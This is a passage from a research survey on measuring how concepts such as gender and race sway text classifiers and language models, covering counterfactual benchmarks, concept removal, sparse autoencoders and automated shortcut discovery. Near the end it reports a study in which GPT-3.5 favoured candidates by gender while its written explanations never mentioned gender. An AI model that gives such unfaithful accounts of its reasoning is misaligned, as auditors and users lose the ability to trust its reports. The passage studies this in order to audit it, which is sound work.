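LIBERTy replaces the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that generate each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses (to predict workplace violence), posts about symptoms (to predict a disease) and personal statements from job applicants (to predict how qualified they are). The equations generate the concepts for one person. The language model GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from these concepts, a short description of the person and a template based on real texts or interview questions.

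To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the random noise, the description and the template, change one concept, and recalculate every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then rewrites the text, always using the most probable next token because random choices would produce an unrelated story. LIBERTy therefore measures a concept's total effect, including its effects through other concepts, whereas the edits in CEBaB were meant to leave the other aspects unchanged. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers another approach, which treats the language model itself as a set of structural equations.

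Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the simulated data, and gave GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 only instructions. They scored each method on two measures. Error distance compares the estimated effects with the real ones, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly identifies which of two possible changes to the same text raises each label's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

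| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Model-written counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
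| Concept erasure with LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Every form of matching beat the model-written counterfactuals, which ordered the effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues think the edits reflect the language model's assumptions about the world rather than the equations behind the data. A comparison of prompts on the personal statements supports this. One prompt told Gemini, which wrote the edits, to keep the confounders fixed and let the concepts that depend on the changed one vary, as the equations do. Another told it to keep all other concepts fixed, which is wrong for a total effect. The second prompt did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57, evidently because Gemini guessed the knock-on changes so badly that it was better not to make any. Toker and colleagues describe the first prompt as the best and used it for their main results, but their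 table shows a lower error for the second.

Matching also had advantages that it might not have in a real audit. GPT-4o wrote both the matched texts and the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the edits, so differences in style may have counted against the edits. The best matching method relied on a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, and it worked far better when the model to be explained was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa (an error of 0.16) than when it was GPT-4o (0.48). For GPT-4o, matching by general sentence similarity was almost as good (0.53). The best method's estimates should also be biased towards zero, because texts that have similar representations in a model trained to predict the label will tend to have the same label. Comparing the method with one that always estimates no effect would show how much this matters.

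### How sensitive are language models to demographic concepts?

The same pairs of texts show how strongly a concept affects each model's predictions. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all label probabilities, so the maximum is 2. The last column of the table shows each concept's effect in the simulated world, which a model should match if it has learned the data well.

| Task and concept | DeBERTa | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Simulated world |
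|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.350 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 1.192 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.758 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| CV: race | 0.715 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CV: gender | 0.432 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| CV: age | 0.613 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The conclusion fits most of the table, but GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in it. The one clear exception is violence prediction, where GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other model in the table, and more strongly than the simulated world warrants.

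The low numbers may also have other causes. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 never saw the training data, so they could not have learned these particular effects from it. They also had low sensitivity to some symptoms in the disease data, which avoiding discrimination would not explain. For general weakness, GPT-4o scored 0.215 and DeBERTa 0.415. Some of the texts may also not have expressed the concept at all. Human annotators could find or infer only 84.7% of the concept values in the personal statements, compared with 98% or more in the other two datasets. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filtered socially sensitive details out of the statements.

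A model can also show low sensitivity to a concept and still be biased. When Toker and colleagues ranked the concepts by their average effect on GPT-4o's judgments of job applicants, race came third, after work experience and education. Matching with the fine-tuned model put age third instead, and the model-written counterfactuals put socioeconomic status third. Both methods therefore left race out of the top three, although it is the concept an auditor would most want to know about. However, these are total effects. Changing an applicant's gender in the simulation can also change their education and experience, so a sensitivity of 0.208 doesn't show that GPT-4o penalised gender itself. Showing that would require comparing applicants who differ only in gender.

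### Information that is present but not used

Researchers can change the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself. The simplest first step is to train a probe to predict the concept from the representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the concept, but the model's final layers may not use it.

A probe can often predict gender correctly from a model's representation even if the representation contains only the person's occupation. In the Bias in Bios training sample described earlier, most nurses were women and most surgeons were men, so a probe that answers "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right about 88% of the time. An auditor might conclude that the model encodes gender, even though it has no information about gender beyond what the occupation implies.

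Iterative nullspace projection tries to go further by deleting what the probe finds. It trains a linear probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, and removes that direction from every representation $r$:

$$r' = r - (w \cdot r)\,w$$

The probe can no longer detect the concept in $r'$, but a new probe might detect it along another direction, so the method repeats both steps until no linear probe can. Amnesic probing then checks whether the model does worse at its task after this deletion, which would mean that the model relied on the concept. LEACE, a newer method, needs only one step to remove all the information a linear probe could use to detect the concept, and it changes the rest of the representation as little as possible.

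### Training a model to forget

Feder and colleagues were more concerned about confounding. Deleting gender from a representation may also delete other properties that are correlated with it, and the method would then attribute their influence to gender. CausaLM therefore has a concept to forget and one or more control concepts to remember. It continues the training of BERT with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

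The first term keeps BERT good at its original training tasks, and the second favors representations from which a small classifier can predict the control concept. The third term has a minus sign, so it favors representations from which another small classifier fails to predict the concept to be forgotten, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Feder and colleagues then train one text classifier on the ordinary BERT and one on the BERT trained to forget the concept. The estimated effect is the average absolute difference between their predictions.

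Feder and colleagues tested this on 33,738 sentences generated from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". The classifier's task is to recognise the person's mood. Changing "Sara" to "Dan", along with any pronouns, gives the counterfactual for gender, and changing it to "Nia" gives the one for race. They made three versions of the data, with no correlation, a weak correlation or a stronger one between the concept and the mood. The simple difference in the table is the difference between the average predictions for sentences with and without the concept, as in the opening example.

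| Concept, correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | Simple difference | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

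CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039, while nullspace projection greatly overestimated every effect. Gender had some effect even when it was uncorrelated with mood in the training data, which suggests that the classifier got this bias from the pretrained BERT. The gap in true positive rates, which De-Arteaga and colleagues used for the biographies, did not capture most of these effects. For gender, the gap was only 0.003 in the data with the stronger correlation, although swapping the gender changed the predictions considerably.

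The simple difference also did badly. Confounding is one possible explanation, and the way changes are averaged is another. The true effect in this study is an average of absolute changes, so increases and decreases add up, whereas in the simple difference they cancel out. This is clearest in a second experiment, where Feder and colleagues deleted all adjectives from product and movie reviews. The true effect was 0.397, CausaLM estimated 0.385, and the simple difference was 0.01. Deleting adjectives presumably makes good reviews look less positive and bad reviews less negative, and these opposite changes nearly cancel when averaged. The simple difference therefore measures something different from the true effect, and most of the gap between 0.01 and 0.397 may have nothing to do with confounding.

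Absolute differences also affect CausaLM's own estimates. Two separately trained classifiers will disagree slightly on most texts, even if the concept has no effect, and absolute differences can't cancel out. This may be why CausaLM's estimate for race without correlation was three times the true effect. The same problem makes the method less suitable for confirming that a small bias is absent.

The BERT trained to forget gender also produced a more accurate classifier. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the data with the stronger gender correlation and tested them on the data without it. The classifier built on the ordinary BERT was right 92.4% of the time, and the one built on the BERT trained to forget gender was right 97.1% of the time.

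On CEBaB, CausaLM did worse than simple matching and nullspace projection did comparatively well, which seems to contradict these results. The main reason may be that nullspace projection tied for first place only on a measure that ignores the size of the effects, so a method can do well on it while overestimating every effect. Another reason, which Abraham and colleagues suggest, is that nullspace projection works on the original classifier, while CausaLM has to train a new one. Having to train a new classifier is also a practical drawback, because an auditor can rarely retrain the one under investigation.

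### How removal can damage a fair classifier

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) raises a more fundamental objection to methods that rely on probes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a probe can use properties other than the concept even when the concept itself is perfectly readable.

In an invented example, the first number in a representation stands for occupation (1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and the second for gender (positive for women, negative for men). The training data contain a female nurse at (1, 0.5), a female surgeon at (−1, 2), a male surgeon at (−1, −0.5) and a male nurse at (1, −2). A gender probe that uses only the second number classifies all four correctly, but the two closest cases are just 0.5 from its boundary. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) also classifies all four correctly, and every case is 1.0 from its boundary. Common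 training methods select for the wider margin, so they produce the probe that mixes occupation with gender.

Projecting out this direction changes the occupation number $m$ of a person with gender number $g$ to

$$m' = 0.64\,m - 0.48\,g$$

Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the first number treats all nurses alike, whatever their gender. Afterwards it doesn't:

| Person | Representation | Score for "nurse" before | Score after |
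|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | 1 | 1.60 |
| Female nurse, few signs of gender | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Female nurse, many signs of gender | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.32 |

The classifier now mistakes the last nurse for a surgeon, so the removal has made a fair classifier biased. Someone using amnesic probing would also wrongly conclude from the lower accuracy that the classifier had relied on gender all along.

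Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained "clean" classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it. Removing the concept from such a classifier should change nothing. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "never". After nullspace projection, the classifier did no better than guessing whenever the probe's training data contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. In two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

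Stopping the removal early doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues also made artificial texts in which they could change the concept directly. At the point where accuracy first dropped, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one setting, more than before the removal. Training a model to forget a concept while it learns its main task had similar problems. On the Twitter data, the resulting classifiers depended on the concept about as much as ordinary ones.

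### Can removal methods be rescued?

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume a fixed representation in which the concept and the task occupy separate parts. But the experiments used RoBERTa without these restrictions and still showed the damage.

A natural remedy is to train the probe on balanced data, with as many male as female nurses and surgeons. Occupation is then less useful to the probe. In the experiment on contradictions, balanced data prevented the collapse. On the artificial texts, however, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without a correlation, so the number of removal steps matters too.

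LEACE avoids the repeated steps and limits the change to the representation, but it still removes some information about correlated concepts. If most nurses in the data are women, occupation predicts gender, so a representation from which no linear probe can predict gender must have lost some information about occupation. This follows from LEACE's guarantee, so it holds for any implementation. LEACE's poor result in LIBERTy is consistent with this, although model-written counterfactuals did no better on the disease data, the only dataset where Toker and colleagues applied LEACE.

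CausaLM's control concepts are a more direct answer, since they protect the properties that removal might damage. When Feder and colleagues tested this, accuracy in predicting the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, while gender became almost unpredictable. CausaLM also removes the concept before the classifier learns the task, so the two goals don't compete during training as they do in the methods Kumar and colleagues tested. But it can protect only properties that have been listed and labeled. Feder and colleagues accept this and argue that methods without an explicit causal graph also make assumptions but don't state them.

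Kumar and colleagues recommend using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, where such pairs are available, or placing requirements on the predictions instead of the representation. Their experiments also suggest a simple check for auditors who still want to use removal. An auditor can train a classifier on biographies of women only, so that it cannot learn a difference between women and men, and then remove gender from its representations. If its predictions of occupation get worse, a similar decline in the predictions of the classifier under investigation is not evidence that it relies on gender.

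## How can biases be found that nobody thought to test?

The methods described so far all test a named concept, so they can reveal only biases that an auditor already suspects. Suppose a screening model gives lower scores to applicants who mention a career break. If women mention career breaks more often than men, an auditor who tests for gender may see a small effect without learning where it comes from. If breaks are equally common in every group the auditor tests, none of the tests will detect the bias.

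Discovery methods first search a model or its data for properties that correlate with the model's predictions. A person then has to work out what each property is and whether the model should be using it.

### Splitting representations into concepts

One place to search is the classifier's own representations. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, collected excerpts, such as single sentences, from texts to which a RoBERTa classifier gave the same label. They stacked the representations of these excerpts as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

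$$A \approx U W^{T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept an excerpt contains. If the concepts are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), an excerpt with the representation (3, 1, 4) contains 3 of the first and 1 of the second. The method doesn't allow negative amounts, so concepts can't cancel each other out. The representations must also be non-negative, so Jourdan and colleagues added a layer to the classifier that turns negative numbers into zeros. RoBERTa's standard classification head has a tanh layer, which can output negative numbers, so the method is harder to apply to a classifier already in use.

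To rank the concepts, the method multiplies their amounts by random numbers $M$ and watches the output $Y$. A concept's importance is the share of the variation in $Y$ that remains, on average, when the random numbers for all other concepts are fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are independent random numbers with equal variance, then $M_1$ contributes four times as much to the variance of $Y$ as $M_2$ does, so their importances are 0.8 and 0.2. Finally, the method deletes words from an excerpt to see which words a concept depends on. A person reads those words and names the concept.

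Jourdan and colleagues used beer reviews to test whether the concepts match human ones. The classifier had learned only to predict the overall rating, but people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance had an F1 score of 0.69 and the best match for palate 0.32. The average over the four aspects was 0.47, against 0.41 for the best of five competing methods. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Jourdan and colleagues picked the best matches using the same annotated reviews they scored them on. The test also doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the concepts. They tested that separately on film reviews, where removing concepts in order of importance changed the output faster than removing them in random order.

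The most important concepts in the film reviews got names like "the worst movie" and "boring/stupid movie", which mostly restate the label. Jourdan and colleagues recommend the method as a way to avoid biased models, but they did not look for a social bias. The method might well miss one, because the factorisation minimises the total error over all excerpts. If one excerpt in 200 mentions a particular religion, a list of 20 concepts can leave that religion out with little increase in that error.

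### Concepts whose removal changes the output

A concept that is easy to find in a representation may have no influence on the prediction, as with probes. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, therefore made influence part of the search. They trained a small network to rewrite each representation as ten concepts and then rebuild it, with an extra reward when switching off a concept changed the classifier's output. They define a concept's impact as

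$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\hat f(x) - \hat f_{-i}(x)\big|$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the output for the rebuilt representation and $\hat f_{-i}(x)$ is the output with concept $i$ switched off.

For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the ten concepts had an average impact of 0.104, compared with 0.057 for the best alternative. For BERT on news articles, the figures were 0.058 and 0.044. Zhao and colleagues report a larger impact than every alternative on all models, but in their table one alternative did better than their method on news articles with a model trained from scratch (0.049 compared with 0.045).

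High scores on this measure are partly a result of training the network to maximise it. The network that rebuilds the representation can also produce vectors that no real text would have, and the classifier's response to those is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to pick the words that mattered most in 100 news articles, and their method gave these words a score of 0.83, against 0.41 for an earlier method. This is evidence that people find the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show which words BERT used.

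One example does seem to explain an error. BERT had classified a world news story about an Olympic basketball game as sports, and the leading concept highlighted "dream team" and "game". For social bias, though, the formula can understate the impact of rare concepts because it averages over all texts. A concept that occurs in 1% of texts and shifts the probability by 0.5 in each has an impact of 0.005, about a twentieth of the figure for film reviews. An auditor looking for harm to a small group would need to average only over the texts that contain the concept.

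### Concept labels from a language model

Another approach is to label the concepts in the texts rather than examine the classifier's internals. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, asked ChatGPT which concepts appear in each text of several review datasets. They took the most frequent concepts that shouldn't affect the label, such as "music" in film reviews, and had ChatGPT mark every text that contains them. On the CEBaB restaurant reviews, where people had already labeled "service", ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 90.4% of the time. The human annotators' average agreement was 92.9%.

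For a classifier with a positive and a negative label, their measure of bias is

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the classifier's accuracy on positive texts with the concept minus its accuracy on positive texts without it, and $\Delta_0$ is the same difference for negative texts. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 92% of positive reviews that mention music and 88% of positive reviews that don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 80% and 88%. The bias is then $\Delta_1 - \Delta_0 = 4 - (-8) = 12$ points in favour of "positive". If positive and negative reviews are equally common in both groups, overall accuracy is 86% for reviews that mention music and 88% for the rest, so comparing overall accuracy would miss most of the bias.

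The small model DistilBERT had a bias of 12.1 points for "music" in film reviews, 11.6 for "style" in shoe reviews and 3.4 for "food" in Yelp reviews, but almost none for "price" in Yelp reviews. Zhou and colleagues tried three repairs on the eight concepts with a bias above 1 point, which averaged 4.9 points. Masking the ten words most closely tied to each concept lowered the average only to about 4.4, and increased the bias for two of the eight. Discarding texts until the labels were balanced lowered the average to 3.4. Having ChatGPT add the concept to existing texts with the rarer label worked best, lowering it to 2.7. The weak result for masking supports the argument that a concept is more than a short list of words, though the test masked only ten words per concept.

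Two results suggest that the measure also reflects something other than a learned shortcut. Zhou and colleagues kept only the positive reviews among those that mention music, which should have increased the bias for "music", but it fell to 8.3 points. And GPT-3.5, given just eight balanced examples in its prompt, had a bias of 11.6 points for "style", the same as DistilBERT after training on 70,000 unbalanced reviews. The measure compares different texts, so it can be confounded. For example, negative reviews that praise a shoe's style may simply be milder than other negative reviews, and so harder for any classifier to label correctly.

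This kind of discovery is also limited to common concepts, because Zhou and colleagues tested only two or three of the most frequent ones in each dataset, none of which was a social group.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A longer list of candidates would leave more room for rare concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites representations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, write the reconstruction of a representation $r$ as

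$$\hat r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i f_i + b$$

Each feature $f_i$ is a direction, $c_i$ is its strength in this text, and $b$ is a constant vector. There are more features than numbers in the representation, sometimes a million. Training minimises

$$\lVert r - \hat r \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_p$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Nobody has to supply labels or concepts, but the features come without names.

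*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that uses such features to reduce bias. The test case was a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, trained on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT first calculates which features contributed most to the classifier's predictions. A person then reads texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. Some features responded to medical or academic terms, others to "he" or to female names. SHIFT then switches off the features judged irrelevant, and the user can retrain the last step of the classifier without them.

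The test data contained men and women in both professions. A classifier that went entirely by gender would get the profession right half the time there, and its predictions would match gender 100% of the time. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gives the results for SHIFT:

| Version | Profession correct | Prediction matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
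| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

A match of 50% would mean no relation to gender, so the classifier had almost stopped using gender, even though its training data contained no female professors or male nurses.

The idea of having people switch off features is older. In *FIND* (2020), crowdworkers looked at word clouds for the features of small neural networks, and the experimenters disabled the features that most workers did not connect with the right label. On two abuse datasets, this unexpectedly increased gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about one gender, so neither keeping nor disabling them was clearly right. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 of 30 on average, the bias fell on almost every measure. Sparse autoencoders help to the extent that they separate the concepts these older features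 mixed. Individual neurons don't seem to separate them, since researchers in the SHIFT experiments could not tell what the neurons with the most influence on the professor-or-nurse task stood for.

Later work replaced the human judge. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model decides which features are unrelated to the profession, and the result is a score for the autoencoder:

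$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The three terms are the accuracy after removal, the accuracy before removal, and the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended task. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the directly trained probe reaches 95%, the score is 0.57, because accuracy rose by 20 of a possible 35 points. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a similar test to compare autoencoders, and reports that both people and a language model judged the selected features to match the intended concepts.

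But these tests have moved away from discovering unknown biases. *Decoding Dark Matter* chose features by their effect on how well the classifier predicts gender, which requires gender labels. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task with a new way to rank features, but the experimenters still picked the gender features by hand. Success on such a test shows that someone who already suspects gender bias can remove it. The original question, whether a feature is relevant to the profession, is more useful for discovery because a person can answer it without suspecting a particular bias. Even so, the experimenters had made gender correlate perfectly with profession in the biographies, and a real bias would be harder to notice.

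An auditor also can't conclude much from failing to find a feature, because a single autoencoder may have no feature for a property that the classifier relies on. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features, and Gadgil and colleagues found that combining several of them improved the removal of spurious correlations.

### A punctuation shortcut that a baseline also found

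In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler tools on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They trained some probes directly on the representations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and others on the autoencoder's features. Adding the feature-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance, even though methods were chosen by their validation results. The feature-based probes also didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

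A single feature exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could look accurate but fail once someone removed the trailing spaces.

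Kantamneni and colleagues then ran a logistic regression, trained on the same task without an autoencoder, over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led to the same discovery. It is therefore hard to attribute the finding to the autoencoder, although they did notice it there first. They also point out that public databases of described features make the inspection quicker, and that an autoencoder can separate several influences that a linear probe mixes into one direction. Since the logistic regression takes less work, it seems sensible for an auditor to run it first.

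### Candidate shortcuts written as code

*UNMASK* goes from training texts to a repaired classifier without human annotation of groups. In the first stage, GPT-4o reads small batches of comments from Civil Comments without their labels. It proposes patterns that might be shortcuts and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance by checking for words from a list. This produced 1,695 candidate patterns.

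The second stage removes duplicates and repairs faulty code, leaving 223 patterns. It then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high for texts with the pattern as for those without it, and the association must also hold on separate data. The ten best patterns go on to the next stage.

An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so the third stage tests the classifier itself. It first checks whether harmless comments with the pattern get the label "toxic" more often than those without it. GPT-4o then edits comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The classifier counts as exploiting the pattern if the probability of "toxic" falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically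 significant. All ten patterns met both criteria on BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the average fall for some of them, in percentage points.

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
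| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

These figures overstate the effect of each pattern. If a comment contains both a religious keyword and an insult, the edit removes both, and the whole change is counted toward each pattern. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns (all but interjections) still passed on BERT.

Six of the ten patterns contain words for social groups, and together they cover six of the eight identities that people annotated in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults and covered none of these identities. This is a clear advantage over word statistics, but GPT-4o's training data probably included text about toxicity classifiers that react to identity terms, so recovering this well-known bias is weaker evidence than finding a new one would be. The same doubt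 applies to other pipelines that use a language model to propose hypotheses about bias, including the one in the next section.

In the fourth stage, the code groups the training texts by label and by whether they contain each pattern. The pipeline then retrains only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of texts from each group. *UNMASK* measures the result by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups (toxic and harmless comments for each of the eight identities).

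| Source of the groups, for BERT | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Single-word statistics | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| GPT-4o's patterns without the tests | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| Single words that passed the same tests | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 90.99% |

An earlier study that used human labels for the groups reached 70.1%, so the automatic groups were about as good. The statistical tests account for some of the gain, since they also improved the single-word version. But the ranking depends on the repair method. With a different method that trains the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, UNMASK's patterns reached 65.96% and single words reached 69.34%. Under that method, using UNMASK's patterns made the classifier wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about every group but also miss more abuse against every group.

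On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns the pipeline could test counted as exploited. Patterns such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions. *UNMASK* presents this as the correct outcome, because such words express what the task measures. Yet the same is true of "idiot" and "stupid" in toxicity detection, and that pattern had the largest effect of all. Either the classifier recognises little toxicity beyond common insults, or the edits made the comments milder while keeping them just toxic enough for the label. In both cases, the test can't settle whether the dependence is spurious.

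Because its patterns are written as code, the pipeline also can't detect a shortcut based on topic, style or implied meaning unless some rule over the text captures it. Such a rule would be very hard to write for the implicit abuse in the COVID-19 tweets, or for the differences that remain in biographies once the gendered words are removed.

Some training methods are designed to suppress unknown shortcuts without describing them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested one that penalises a classifier for relying on relationships whose strength varies between parts of the training data. When they reversed an artificial shortcut in the test data, the method beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 points. But someone has to divide the training data into parts where the shortcut's strength differs, and an auditor gets no description of what the classifier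 was relying on.

### Discovering what sways a language model as judge

Developers often use language models to choose the better of two answers. Such a judge is in effect a text classifier with the labels "A" and "B". Its known biases, such as a preference for long answers, were mostly found by people testing their own suspicions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for others. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge them too. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences.

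Eighteen of the autoencoder's 32 features had descriptions that passed a check on new pairs, compared with only four from an older technique, principal component analysis. Neither method's features predicted the judges' choices well. The autoencoder's had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had descriptions that passed. The 18 descriptions therefore leave out much of what influences these judges.

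Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises an answer's chance of winning, with length and the other features held constant. All three models favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that focus on flexibility, whereas people slightly favoured flexibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 favoured answers that fulfil harmful requests about six percentage points less than people did. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured answers about facts and formal processes, as opposed to lawsuits or surveillance technology, about 16 points more than the site's users did.

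These are not necessarily all defects, since a developer may well want a judge to be stricter about harmful requests than the average person. The estimates are also only associations. The features come from a separate model's representation of the answers, not from inside the judges, and nobody edited an answer to test whether the judge's decision would change.

### Who names a concept, and how to check the name

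A discovered feature is only a direction or a pattern of activity until somebody describes it, and a wrong description can hide a bias. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the most useful feature for each of their tasks. One feature identified texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the descriptions for signs of bias by national origin would have missed this feature.

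Descriptions can also be too broad. A feature described as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. If the same happened with a feature for a religious group, switching it off would repair the classifier in only one language.

Jourdan and colleagues named their concepts themselves, and they acknowledge that another person might choose different names. Wedgwood and colleagues used a more rigorous procedure, in which GPT-5.1 proposed a description after seeing the five pairs of answers on which a feature was strongest. A smaller model then read up to 100 other pairs and chose the answer in each that better fitted the description, and a statistical test compared its choices with the feature's actual values. This guards against descriptions that fit only the first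 five pairs, but an inaccurate description can still pass. If the model always picks one of the two answers and the test corrects for 32 features, a description that fits about 66 of 100 pairs would pass. The check also covers only pairs on which the feature is strong, so it can miss errors in weaker cases.

UNMASK defines each pattern by code, which anybody can run to see which texts it selects. The pattern's short name can still mislead. One of the ten patterns is named "racism- or supremacy-related terms", and its code contains the words "black" and "white". The name is fair if these words occur only in phrases like "white supremacy". If the code also matches "my black neighbour", the pattern is partly an identity term, but a reader who saw only the name would think it reasonable for a toxicity classifier to react to it.

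## Do language models name the concepts that sway their decisions?

A language model that reads a résumé and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get an interview is a text classifier. It can also write out its reasons, often before it answers, in a chain of thought. These reasons usually refer to concepts, such as the candidate's experience, so they give the auditor a concept-based explanation with almost no effort. The auditor can check this explanation by comparing the stated reasons with each concept's causal effect on the answer.

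In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

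Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. For each concept $C$ in a question $x$, they first measure how much the model's answers $Y$ change when the concept takes other values:

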